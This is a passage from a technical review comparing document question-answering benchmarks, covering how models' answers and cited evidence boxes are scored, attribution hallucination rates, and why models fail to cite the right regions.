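Qwen3-VL-8B has a mean recall of 1.0%, so at most 1.7% of its responses can have passed by recall. Its SAA is 7.5%, so at least 5.8 of those 7.5 points come from the judge alone. GPT-5.4 has a mean recall of 31.0%, so at most 51.7% of its responses can have passed by recall. Its SAA is 59.0%, so at least 7.3 of those points come from the judge alone.

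This limit is loose for GPT-5.4. It assumes that every pass has a recall of exactly 0.6, which is possible only with five crucial elements or a multiple of five. A tighter limit follows from the number of elements. A passing response can fall short of full recall only if the question has three or more. The largest shortfall for the number of elements comes from matching two of three, which is 1/3 short with two elements beyond the first. Each element beyond the first therefore accounts for a shortfall of at most 1/6. CiteVQA has 2,969 crucial elements for 1,897 questions, which is 0.565 per question beyond the first. So:

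share of responses that can pass by recall ≤ r + 0.565 / 6 = r + 0.094

The table applies whichever limit is lower. All figures are percentages of responses.

| Model | Mean recall | SAA | Most that can pass by recall | Least that pass by relevance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 66.0 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 45.4 | 65.4 | 54.8 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0 | 59.0 | 40.4 | 18.6 |
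| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 11.3 | 22.5 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 6.2 | 19.1 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.0 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 5.8 |

At minimum, nearly a third of GPT-5.4's passes and more than three quarters of Qwen3-VL-8B's depend on the judge alone. The true shares are probably higher, because some responses with good recall had wrong answers and so didn't pass. The minimum for Gemini-3.1-Pro is too low to be informative, because its recall is high enough to account for almost all its passes, but that doesn't prove those passes had good recall.

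Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the "or" by scoring, with and without the recall route, the responses in which Qwen3-VL-8B quoted its evidence. Removing the route lowered SAA from 22.4% to 19.1% before the model was trained in citation, and from 33.8% to 27.4% afterward. Only 3.3 and 6.4 points therefore depended on the recall route. The judge had accepted the other passing responses, although many of them probably also had enough recall.

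### DocAttriBench: no second route

De Grandis and colleagues use a stricter rule for evidence. Their overall answer correctness is 1 if both of these hold, and otherwise 0:

answer accuracy > 0.5 and box F1 > 0.5

Answer accuracy is the share of pieces of information in the reference answer that have a match in the tested model's answer. A language model splits the tested model's answer into pieces, and software then compares them with the reference pieces. Numbers must match exactly. Text matches if its similarity, based on how many characters would have to change to make the two pieces identical, is above 0.5.

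DocAttriBench requires an answer to get more than half of the reference pieces right, so an answer with two pieces must get both right, while an answer with three needs only two. CiteVQA gives a grade of 4 only to answers that cover all the key points, so DocAttriBench is more lenient about long answers.

It is less lenient about boxes. Software pairs each predicted box with at most one reference box and accepts pairs with an IoU above 0.5. Nearly every question in the test has one reference box. If a model draws k boxes and one of them matches:

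box F1 = 2 / (k + 1)

A response that cites only the correct box gets an F1 of 1. One extra box lowers F1 to 0.67, and two lower it to exactly 0.5, which fails. A model can therefore cite at most one extra box and still pass, whereas CiteVQA's recall route sets no limit on extra boxes.

A box that misses the reference fails, even if a judge would find its content relevant. This rule is easier to defend on DocAttriBench than it would be on CiteVQA, because the model sees a single page and the makers tried to remove questions with evidence in several places. Their test for such evidence didn't apply to most of the test questions, however, so some good boxes probably still fail. CiteVQA's documents average about 40 pages, so a fact can appear in many more places, and it is more useful there to accept evidence that a judge finds relevant.

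In *Chain of Evidence*, Liu and colleagues accept a box if it passes either of two geometric tests, one on its IoU and the other on the position of its centre, so neither test needs a judge. But they score the answer separately, so their localisation score doesn't show how often correct answers come with correct evidence.

### What two separate pass rates can establish

Let a be the share of responses with a passing answer and b the share with passing evidence. For any rule that requires both:

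a + b − 1 ≤ joint score ≤ the smaller of a and b

If a + b is less than 1, the lower limit is 0. The joint score reaches its upper limit when the less frequent success always occurs with the other, and its lower limit when the two kinds of failure overlap as little as possible. If the two successes were independent, the joint score would be a × b.

The limits are often far apart. If a and b are both 60%, the joint score can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so two models with the same separate scores could differ threefold in how often they give an answer that a reader can check.

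De Grandis and colleagues publish separate and joint scores, which show where real results fall. These scores are for Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, on four of the datasets in their test. The separate scores are averages of answer accuracy and box F1, not exact pass rates, so the limits are approximate.

| Dataset | Answer accuracy (%) | Box F1 (%) | Limits on the joint score (%) | If unrelated (%) | Actual joint score (%) |
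|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 72.9 | 41.8 | 14.7–41.8 | 30.5 | 29.3 |
| VisualMRC | 68.2 | 56.7 | 24.9–56.7 | 38.7 | 36.6 |
| SlideVQA | 73.2 | 30.6 | 3.8–30.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| LongDocURL | 51.6 | 47.4 | 0–47.4 | 24.5 | 24.9 |

On these four datasets and the other three, the actual joint scores are within about 2 points of the product expected if the two successes were unrelated. This is surprising, because a model that has found the right part of the page should be better placed to answer, and easy questions should make both tasks easier. Either effect would push the joint score above the product. For this model, answering a question and drawing a box around the evidence look like largely separate skills, though using averages in place of pass rates could hide a modest link.

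### The attribution hallucination rate

SAA is a share of all responses, so a wrong answer lowers it just as a wrong citation does. The attribution hallucination rate, or AH, isolates the citations by counting only responses with correct answers:

AH = 1 − SAA / share of responses with Ans ≥ 4

If 80 of 100 answers earn at least a 4 and 20 responses pass SAA, then AH is 1 − 20/80 = 75%.

Ma and colleagues named the phenomenon but don't report this rate. As evidence of the phenomenon, they point to the gap between a model's average answer score and its SAA, such as 87.1 and 59.0 for GPT-5.4. That gap isn't the rate because it is a difference, which doesn't account for how many answers were correct. Also, the average answer score is the average grade multiplied by 20, not the share of correct answers. If every answer earned a 3, the average score would be 60 and the share of correct answers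 would be zero.

Liu and colleagues do publish AH from their rerun, which makes it possible to recover the missing share:

share of correct answers = SAA / (1 − AH)

For Qwen3.5-27B, this is 16.1 / (1 − 0.821), or about 90%. The table shows the same calculation for three other models that wrote their own box coordinates. The gap is in points, and the other figures from SAA onwards are percentages.

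| Model | Average answer score | SAA | Gap | Correct answers | AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.5 | 1.0 | 38.5 | 24 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.6 | 1.4 | 58.2 | 47 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.7 | 9.2 | 69.5 | 71 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 16.1 | 75.7 | 90 | 82.1 |

The gap is misleading here. Gemma-3-12B has the smallest gap only because it answers so few questions correctly, and about 96% of its correct answers lack adequate citations. Qwen3.5-27B has the largest gap but the lowest AH.

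For the models in the original study, the published averages give only a range for AH. GPT-5.4's average grade is 87.1 / 20 = 4.355. Its share of correct answers is lowest if every failing answer earned a 3 and every passing one a 5, which gives (4.355 − 3) / 2 = 68%. The share is highest, at 100%, if every answer earned a 4 or 5. Its AH is therefore between 13% and 41%. The saved grades would give the exact figure.

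A low AH doesn't by itself make a model useful. When the models quoted their evidence instead of writing coordinates, Qwen3-VL-8B had an AH of 41.2% and an SAA of 22.4%, while Qwen3.5-27B had an AH of 40.5% and an SAA of 51.5%. Correct answers from the two models were about equally likely to have adequate citations, but Qwen3.5-27B gave more than twice as many correct answers.

AH is also measured on different questions for each model, because it covers only the questions that model answered correctly. A model that can answer only easy questions might have a low AH because the evidence for them is also easy to find. To check whether this affected their comparison of quotes with coordinates, Liu and colleagues recalculated each model's AH using only the questions it had answered correctly with both methods. The largest change was from 47.1% to 43.0%, far too small to explain differences of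 20 points or more between the methods. The same check would be worthwhile when comparing different models, because the questions they answer correctly can differ much more than those one model answers correctly with each method.

"Hallucination" here also includes correct answers with no citation. When asked for coordinates, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B produced a readable box in only 33.1% of its responses, and about 48% of its answers were correct. At least 15% of its responses (66.9 + 48 − 100) were therefore correct but had no readable box, which is close to a third of its correct answers. Most of these would have failed for lack of a citation, a less serious fault than pointing a reader to the wrong table.

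Finally, AH uses the same "or" as SAA. After citation training, Qwen3-VL-8B had an AH of 28.4%, but it would have been 42.0% without the option to pass on recall. An AH is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the evidence test behind it.

### Similar rates in medicine and law

Researchers outside document question answering have used similar conditional rates. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to keep their reasoning consistent with evidence, using heart diagnoses from hospital records and questions from the American bar exam. The paper sorts each prediction by whether it is correct and by how well the evidence supports the reasoning. To measure support, a natural language inference model compares the reasoning with each section of evidence and subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment. The section with the value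 furthest from zero decides the result.

| Value | Correct prediction | Incorrect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Evidence-based | Grounded error |
| From −0.5 to 0.5 | Weakly supported | Unsupported error |
| Below −0.5 | Lucky guess | Hallucination |

Their faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions that are evidence-based, so 1 minus faithfulness corresponds to AH. Dividing the evidence-based share of all predictions by faithfulness again gives the share that are correct. On heart diagnoses, before any such training, 43.8% of Llama-3.3-70B's predictions were evidence-based and its faithfulness was 71.9%, so 61% were correct. For GPT-oss-20B the figures were 24.9% and 40.2%, so 62% were correct. The two models were right about equally often, but the evidence supported the reasoning behind a much smaller share of GPT-oss-20B's correct diagnoses.

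The same calculation separates training's effect on accuracy from its effect on support. On the bar exam, faithfulness for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 32.8% to 67.6%, and evidence-based answers rose from 18.8% to 41.0%. The share of correct answers rose only from 57% to 61%, so nearly all the improvement was in support. However, training rewarded the models for scoring well on this kind of inference test, so some of the rise may come from wording that suits the test. The test is also easier to pass than a citation check, because the model doesn't have to identify where its evidence is, and one section that strongly supports the reasoning can outweigh several that mildly contradict it.

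*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a "Right-Answer-Wrong-Reason" rate for legal agents, which are language models that work through a question in steps and call search tools. The rate is the share of correct final answers whose record of steps contains at least one error. On average across 18 systems, 68% of correct answers came with an error about the law, such as a statute that doesn't exist or a rule applied wrongly, and 37% came with an error in the process, such as misreading a search result.

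These rates are not directly comparable with AH. A single error anywhere in the record counts toward them, even if the answer didn't depend on it, and a longer record has more room for errors. The questions were also unusually hard. For questions with a fixed answer, Zhou and colleagues kept only those that six models had failed in all four attempts. Correct answers to such questions are probably guesses more often than correct answers in ordinary legal work.

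## What models score and why they fail

The leading models of early 2026 answered most questions about long documents correctly, but many seldom marked the right evidence, so their joint scores were low. A low score can mean that a model chose the wrong evidence, or that it found the right passage but drew the box in the wrong place.

### Scores on CiteVQA

Ma and colleagues published scores for 20 models in May 2026. Every model received the same instructions, and the GPT and Gemini models ran at their highest reasoning settings. The table lists nine of the models, with scores out of 100.

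| Model | Average answer score | Page recall | Localisation recall | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 86.1 | 87.9 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 84.5 | 91.8 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.2 | 90.3 | 27.4 | 47.0 |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 64.4 | 28.5 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 69.3 | 18.2 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B (best open model) | 72.3 | 57.8 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
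| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (lowest SAA) | 48.4 | 22.6 | 3.0 | 6.2 |

Answer scores don't predict the other scores well. Qwen3.6-Plus, a closed model from Alibaba, answered almost as well as Gemini-3.1-Pro but had less than a quarter of Gemini's SAA. Page recall doesn't predict localisation recall well either. Gemini-2.5-Pro cited 90% of the pages with crucial evidence but matched only 27% of the crucial elements. The open models also had trouble finding the right pages, and none cited more than 61% of them.

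Scores also varied by document type. Gemini-3.1-Pro reached an SAA of 85.0 on academic and technical documents, while no model scored above 63.3 on newspapers, magazines and similar publications, whose layouts are less regular.

Scores also depended on how many documents came with the question and how many of them held the evidence.

| Model and score | One document | Several documents, evidence in one | Several documents, evidence in more than one |
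|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, recall | 68.9 | 69.4 | 55.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, SAA | 76.0 | 79.7 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.4, recall | 35.9 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.4, SAA | 61.7 | 56.9 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, recall | 15.2 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, SAA | 25.0 | 21.6 | 17.8 |

Gemini-3.1-Pro's recall fell only when the evidence was spread over several documents, while GPT-5.4 lost 10 points of recall as soon as other documents were present. Ma and colleagues write that spread-out evidence consistently gives the lowest SAA, but this holds for only 15 of the 20 models. Each column covers different questions, so some of the differences may come from the questions.

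A further test kept the same questions but removed the documents that contained no evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B's answer score rose from 53.3 to 66.7, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 73.1 to 81.6. The extra documents had made answering harder for both models, though the test did not cover citations.

Newer models have since replaced all the Gemini and GPT models in these tables. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before CiteVQA appeared. The scores therefore describe models from that spring and the year before, when some companies were improving quickly. From Gemini-2.5-Pro (June 2025) to Gemini-3.1-Pro (February 2026), SAA rose by 29 points, while the answer score rose by only 4. From GPT-5.2 (December 2025) to GPT-5.4 (March 2026), SAA rose by 25 points.

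However, newer models don't always cite better. The newer Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had a higher answer score than Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B (76.5 against 72.3), but its localisation recall was 5.4%, less than half that of the older model.

### Smaller page images

Part of the gap between closed and open models may come from the images they received. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.6-Plus page images at the full 150 dots per inch, but shrank pages for the open models to at most 1,024 pixels on the longer side. At that size, a US letter page keeps 39% of its pixels, and 10-point type shrinks from about 21 pixels high to 13. GLM-5V-Turbo, a closed model, had a lower limit of 768 pixels.

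To see how much this matters, they shrank the pages further for Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B. The type heights below are for 10-point type on a letter page.

| Longer side of the page | Type height | Recall | Relevance | Answer score | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pixels | 13 pixels | 11.3 | 35.3 | 72.3 | 22.5 |
| About 724 pixels (half as many pixels in total) | 9 pixels | 4.2 | 23.6 | 66.8 | 11.8 |
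| 512 pixels (a quarter as many) | 6 pixels | 1.6 | 17.2 | 53.5 | 5.3 |

Halving the number of pixels cut SAA by almost half and recall by nearly two thirds, but lowered the answer score by only 8%. Apparently, a model can still read much of a page when the resolution is too low for it to place a box accurately.

SAA roughly doubled each time the number of pixels doubled, with no levelling off up to 1,024, the largest size tested. Ma and colleagues call 1,024 pixels a "saturation point" for most current models because larger pages would exceed many models' input limits. Some open models might have scored noticeably higher with larger images, if they could take them.

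Image size can't explain the whole gap. Seed2.0-Pro, a closed model from ByteDance, received the same 1,024-pixel pages as the open models and scored 44.1, about twice the best open model's score. Qwen3.6-Plus received full-size pages but scored only 17.5.

### Scores with a single page

Scores on DocAttriBench are also low, although the model has only one page to search. De Grandis and colleagues tested 15 general-purpose open models without extra training. They measured overall correctness, the share of questions with both an acceptable answer and an acceptable box. Qwen3-VL-32B scored highest, with a reported average of 25.4% over the seven source datasets, though the seven printed scores average 25.9%. The next best, Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged 9.4%.

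They then made the task easier by giving the model the correct answer and asking only for the box. Qwen3-VL-32B's average box F1 rose from about 40% to 47%. Even with the page and the answer, it failed to mark the right region about half the time. Most of its difficulty must therefore come from locating the evidence on the page or expressing that location as coordinates.

Training helped far more. De Grandis and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on DocAttriBench's training set, for 24 hours on two GPUs. The best, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, reached 37.0% overall correctness. The table gives its scores on four of the datasets before and after training. Only one of the four contributed training examples.

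| Dataset | Used in training | Answer accuracy (%) | Box F1 (%) | Overall correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Yes | 67.7 → 61.9 | 14.6 → 75.3 | 10.8 → 44.1 |
| LongDocURL | No | 43.1 → 50.3 | 19.8 → 69.4 | 7.0 → 31.8 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | No | 52.2 → 44.4 | 14.9 → 66.7 | 7.7 → 27.6 |
| VisualWebBench | No | 63.1 → 69.1 | 16.8 → 36.8 | 8.6 → 26.8 |

Most of the improvement came from better box placement, and answers got worse on two of the four datasets. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning the labelling method, because the same software produced the training labels and many of the test labels. That can't be the main reason for the gain on LongDocURL, which supplied its own evidence boxes. A small model can evidently learn to place boxes much better, at least on single pages.

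### Complete evidence chains

DocScope requires a chain of evidence, not only a box. A chain is complete if it has all the required pages, regions and facts. The table gives Feng and colleagues' results for six closed models from the first half of 2026, most of which have since been replaced. The last two columns are shares of each model's correct answers.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Strict region F1 (%) | Complete chain (%) | Pages and facts complete, regions not (%) |
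|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 39.7 | 14.0 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0 | 42.9 | 17.4 | 43.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 44.5 | 22.6 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 68.1 | 36.2 | 19.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.8 | 29.6 | 9.0 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.7 | 57.4 | 29.1 | 28.4 |

GPT-5.4 gave the fewest correct answers of the six models but the highest number of complete chains, with 136 compared to 83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten of the 12 open models gave a complete chain for fewer than 5% of their correct answers.

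These shares are low partly because a complete chain must cover every evidence region, and a question has about four on average. If a model had a 75% chance of covering each of four regions, independently, it would cover all four only 32% of the time. A model with 29% complete chains may therefore still find most of the individual regions.

Feng and colleagues also tested which missing information limited accuracy. They gave four models the correct pages, then added the coordinates of the correct regions, then added the facts in those regions. The pages alone raised Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B's accuracy by 11.6 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 4.1. The coordinates added little, and the facts added the most, bringing Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 92.0%.

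They conclude from this that extracting facts is the main bottleneck, a bigger one than locating regions. However, the test favours that conclusion. When a question asks for a single fact, supplying the fact supplies the answer. The models also received the regions as text coordinates rather than as crops, and a model that writes coordinates badly may also read them badly.

Accuracy also fell when the required pages were far apart or formed several separate groups, but it showed no clear trend with how early or late in the document the pages appeared.

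### CiteVQA's four kinds of failure

To find out whether SAA mostly penalises untidy boxes, Ma and colleagues sorted every response that failed it into one of four categories.

| Category | Condition | Share of failed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Answer score below 4 | The remainder, between 43% and 64% |
| Wrong page | Acceptable answer, but a citation to the wrong page or no box at all | 34.8% to 51.7%, together with wrong element |
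| Wrong element | Right page, but little or no overlap with any crucial element | See above |
| Imprecise boundary | Right page, and a box that overlaps a crucial element substantially | 1.0% to 5.0% |

The ranges cover the different models. Ma and colleagues conclude that when a correct answer fails, the model has usually cited the wrong evidence, and that imprecise drawing is rarely the cause.

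The shares include wrong answers. Using the published ranges, imprecise boxes still account for only a small share of the correct answers that failed, between 1.0 / (1.0 + 51.7), or 2%, and 5.0 / (5.0 + 34.8), or 13%.

Some responses in the last category have no imprecise box. Suppose a question has two crucial elements, and a model boxes one perfectly and omits the other. The response's recall is 0.5, so it can fail SAA. The sorting uses only the best-matching pair of boxes, so it classifies this response as an imprecise boundary even though the fault is missing evidence.

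The categories "wrong page" and "wrong element" are harder to interpret because they depend on where the box is, and a model can misplace a box even when it has chosen the right evidence. Ma and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B answered correctly, but the crops from its boxes were blank or incomplete. The model is unlikely to have chosen a blank part of the page as its evidence.

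### Quotes instead of coordinates

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland tested whether coordinates were the obstacle. They ran six open models twice on the 719 verified CiteVQA questions. In one run the models followed CiteVQA's instructions and wrote coordinates. In the other they wrote an answer and a list of word-for-word quotes, such as a sentence, a table row or a caption. Software turned the quotes into boxes in four steps:

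1. MinerU divides every page into blocks.
2. An embedding model converts an image of each block, and the text of each quote, into lists of numbers. Similar content gets similar numbers.
3. A matching program gives each quote a different block, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity. It searches the whole document and ignores any page number the model gives.
4. The page and outline of each matched block become the citation.

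The table gives the result with coordinates first, then with quotes. AH is the share of correct answers whose citations fail the evidence test.

| Model | Localisation recall (%) | SAA (%) | AH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 → 39.9 | 1.4 → 22.4 | 97.0 → 41.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 1.3 → 34.9 | 3.8 → 24.7 | 92.1 → 47.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.0 → 25.9 | 11.0 → 29.6 | 87.3 → 65.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.1 → 46.9 | 16.1 → 51.5 | 82.1 → 40.5 |
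| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3 → 29.9 | 1.0 → 10.7 | 95.9 → 48.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8 → 44.5 | 9.2 → 42.4 | 87.1 → 38.6 |

Answer scores changed by at most 2.3 points for five of the models. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.2 points, mostly on questions that need a calculation. CiteVQA's instructions included a worked calculation, but the quoting instructions did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to this difference, saying the example led the model to write out its arithmetic.

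Some of the improvement comes from models that had often failed to write a readable box. Qwen3-VL-8B gave a readable citation in 61.5% of its responses when citing with coordinates and 97.5% when citing with quotes. But Gemma-4-31B's recall rose from 7.8% to 44.5% with quotes, even though its share of readable citations fell from 99.4% to 88.3%.

### Recall at looser and stricter thresholds

Lowering the IoU needed to pass would raise the coordinate scores only a little. The next table shows how often citations point to the right page and how often they also reach a given IoU with the required element. The figures in that table and the one after it cover all 719 responses, so they can differ slightly from those above.

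| Model and method | Right page (%) | IoU 0.1 (%) | IoU 0.3 (%) | IoU 0.5 (%) | IoU 0.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, coordinates | 30.7 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, quotes | 63.2 | 42.3 | 40.7 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, coordinates | 33.6 | 13.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, quotes | 32.7 | 26.5 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, coordinates | 45.5 | 22.0 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
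| Qwen3.5-27B, quotes | 56.1 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 44.5 | 43.8 |

When models cite by quoting, recall hardly depends on the overlap threshold, because each citation takes the outline of a whole block and usually either fits the evidence well or misses it. When they cite by coordinates, most boxes on the right page overlap the evidence by less than 0.1, so Ma and colleagues are right that the failures go well beyond imprecise box edges.

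Qwen3.5-9B reached the right page about equally often with either method, but its recall at 0.5 was more than six times as high with quotes.

### What the search program contributes

The improvement might come from the parser and search program that the quoting method adds, so Liu and colleagues ran several controls to check.

One control replaced each box the model drew with the parser block it overlapped most on the same page, or with the nearest block if it overlapped none, so that the boxes had the same tidy outlines as the quotes. Another searched with the question alone and returned as many blocks as the model had cited with quotes. A variation added the model's answer to the search text. The last control matched the quotes to blocks by shared words instead of using the embedding model. All figures are recall at an IoU of 0.5.

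| Model | Quotes, full method (%) | Quotes, shared words (%) | Own boxes (%) | Own boxes moved to blocks (%) | Question alone (%) | Question and answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.9 | 28.5 | 0.3 | 9.8 | 27.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 34.8 | 24.3 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 27.6 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2 | 20.7 | 3.9 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.5 | 32.4 | 7.8 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 40.5 |
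| Gemma-3-12B | 29.9 | 25.5 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 29.1 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 44.5 | 33.9 | 7.8 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 42.8 |

Moving the boxes to blocks raised recall, but it stayed far below that of the quotes, so tidy outlines explain only a small part of the gap. The models often placed their boxes closer to a different paragraph or table than to the right one.

Using only the question, the search program found 23% to 29% of the evidence, much more than any model's own boxes did. Recall was 13 to 19 points higher with quotes from Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, but only 2.5 points higher with quotes from Qwen3.5-9B and 0.8 points higher with quotes from Gemma-3-12B. For those last two models, searching with the question alone could account for nearly all of the recall.

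Adding the answer to the search raised recall for every model, and for three of them it gave higher recall than the quotes did. Liu and colleagues treat this as a second way of extracting location information from a model's own words. A simpler explanation, in at least some cases, is that a correct answer shares names and numbers with the passage that supports it, so a search can find that passage whether or not the model could have pointed to it.

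Quotes are better evidence than coordinates that a model had identified the passage, but many were not word for word. Depending on the model, 15% to 40% matched a block exactly, and 39% to 57% matched exactly or closely. The embedding model made up for much of the loose wording. Matching by shared words still found 21% to 34% of the evidence, several times as much as the coordinates did.

The quotes also contained information that the answers lacked. For each question, Liu and colleagues took the better of two results, one from the quotes and one from the search with question and answer. Recall averaged 51.9% across these models and a trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 40.8% for the question-and-answer search alone. Combining that search with the question-only search instead added only 2.4 points.

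Using the same parser as the benchmark explains little of the gain. CiteVQA's reference boxes come from a version of MinerU, which also supplied the blocks, but replacing MinerU with Docling as the source of the blocks lowered the recall of the quotes by only about 4 to 6 points.

### Misplaced boxes and missing evidence

Much of the two studies' apparent disagreement about why models fail comes from how they define "wrong element". Liu and colleagues give an example question about which programming tool a project used in its data-management phase. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly and named the right page, but its two boxes were below the passage and didn't touch it. CiteVQA's rules classify this as a wrong element. When the same model quoted its evidence, the quote led to the right paragraph, with an IoU of 0.98.

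The citations that CiteVQA categorizes as failures are wrong for the reader who receives them, but this doesn't establish that the model had picked out the wrong passage. A large share of the six open models' failures disappears when the models can quote. AH roughly halved for five of them, and for three of those five, the quotes clearly outperformed using the question as a search query.

DocScope gives some indirect evidence about closed models, which Liu and colleagues didn't test this way. For five of the six closed models in the earlier table, 40% to 44% of correct answers identified all the required pages and stated all the required facts but didn't mark every region the evidence came from. GPT-5.4's response to the contract question fits this pattern, since it named the right table but boxed another one.

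Other failures remain when models quote. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Liu and colleagues traced what happened to each of the 1,034 crucial elements.

| Outcome with quotes | Share of crucial elements (%) |
|---|---|
| Found | 35 |
| Among the top five matches for a quote, but not in the final citation | 16 |
| No parser block fits the reference box | 14 |
| A block fits, but it is not among the top five matches for any quote | 35 |

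The last row consists mostly of evidence the model never quoted. In one case, the model was asked for the emission thresholds that define a major source of pollution. It quoted related passages from pages 6 to 8, but the required paragraph was on page 17, and the model's answer was also wrong. Ma and colleagues describe this kind of failure, and changing the citation format doesn't fix it.

Quoting also works badly for charts and pictures, which may contain no words to quote. Qwen3-VL-8B's quotes recovered 38% of the text elements and 35% of the tables, but only 10% of the figures. When asked about the colours and shapes of markers in a chart, the model described the chart instead of quoting from it, and the search program matched the description to a heading on the previous page.

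Coordinates can point to a chart directly, and models can learn to write them. In single documents, Gemini-3.1-Pro matched 68.9% of the crucial evidence, while the six open models matched at most 8.1% using the same coordinate format. Liu and colleagues conclude that most open models have not had enough training in this skill. This agrees with the large gains De Grandis and colleagues got from a day of training.

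## What a pass/fail score gains and loses

A person who checks answers against their sources needs both the answer and the citation to be right. SAA requires both to pass, so it roughly counts the responses such a person could accept. Feng and colleagues defend their complete evidence chains similarly, arguing that if one page, region or fact is missing, the answer can't be verified even if it is correct.

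Averages don't have this property, because a good answer can make up for a bad citation. GPT-5.4's response on the contract scored 5 for the answer and 1 for relevance. Its average is 3 out of 5, the same as for a half-right answer with half-right evidence.

The same thing happens when comparing whole models. On CiteVQA, Qwen3.6-Plus has an average answer score of 85.9 and an average relevance of 25.0, while Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B has an answer score of 72.3 and a relevance of 35.3. Averaging the two scores puts Qwen3.6-Plus ahead, 55.5 to 53.8, because its answers score higher. But its SAA is lower, 17.5 against 22.5, because Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B more often gave an acceptable answer and acceptable evidence together.

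A single percentage is also easy to explain and compare. An SAA of 22.5 means that 22.5% of responses passed, whereas an average of 53.8 could describe many different sets of responses. But SAA counts a response that nearly passes the same as an empty response.

### When the better average loses

Suppose two models answer every question correctly, and neither ever passes on localisation recall, so only the relevance grade matters.

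| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance grades | Always 3 | 5 on 40% of questions, 1 on 60% |
| Mean relevance | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Responses graded 3 or higher | 100% | 40% |
| Responses graded 4 or higher (SAA) | 0% | 40% |

Model A has the higher mean but an SAA of zero. Which model is better depends on the reader. Model A's citations always contain most of the evidence, so someone who only wants to find the right part of a long report might prefer it. Model B's citations are either perfect or nearly useless. An auditor who needs complete citations would prefer Model B, which also scores higher on SAA.

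Ma and colleagues published a real example of this but did not comment on it. These are two models' scores on the 423 questions whose evidence is spread across several documents.

| Score out of 100 | Qwen3.6-Plus | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer score | 81.2 | 53.5 |
| Average relevance | 21.3 | 14.6 |
| Localisation recall | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| SAA | 9.8 | 10.7 |

Qwen3.6-Plus scores higher than Qwen3.5-9B on all three averages, by a wide margin for answers, but has a lower SAA. Only 9.8% of Qwen3.6-Plus's responses passed, so even if all of those had a grade of 5, they would account for 9.8 of its 21.3 relevance points. At least 11.5 points came from responses that failed and added nothing to SAA. For Qwen3.5-9B, a similar calculation shows that failed responses contributed at most 7.1 points.

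A gap of 0.9 points is about four responses, so it doesn't show that Qwen3.5-9B is better. Some of its passes may be doubtful, since on another part of the benchmark it passed more often than it found the right pages. Still, a lead of 28 points in answer quality disappeared.

### Moving the cut-off

Models A and B also swap places if the pass mark drops from 4 to 3. DocScope gives a real example with its strict and lenient region scores. Only the lenient score counts regions that a model's boxes partly cover. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats Claude Opus 4.7 on the strict score, 44.5 to 42.9, but loses on the lenient one, 55.3 to 63.0. Opus evidently found more of the regions but more often left out part of them.

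A cut-off also distorts the size of an improvement. The table shows how a hypothetical model's pass rate changes as its average citation quality rises in equal steps. Citation quality varies from question to question along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one grade, and a citation passes at 4.

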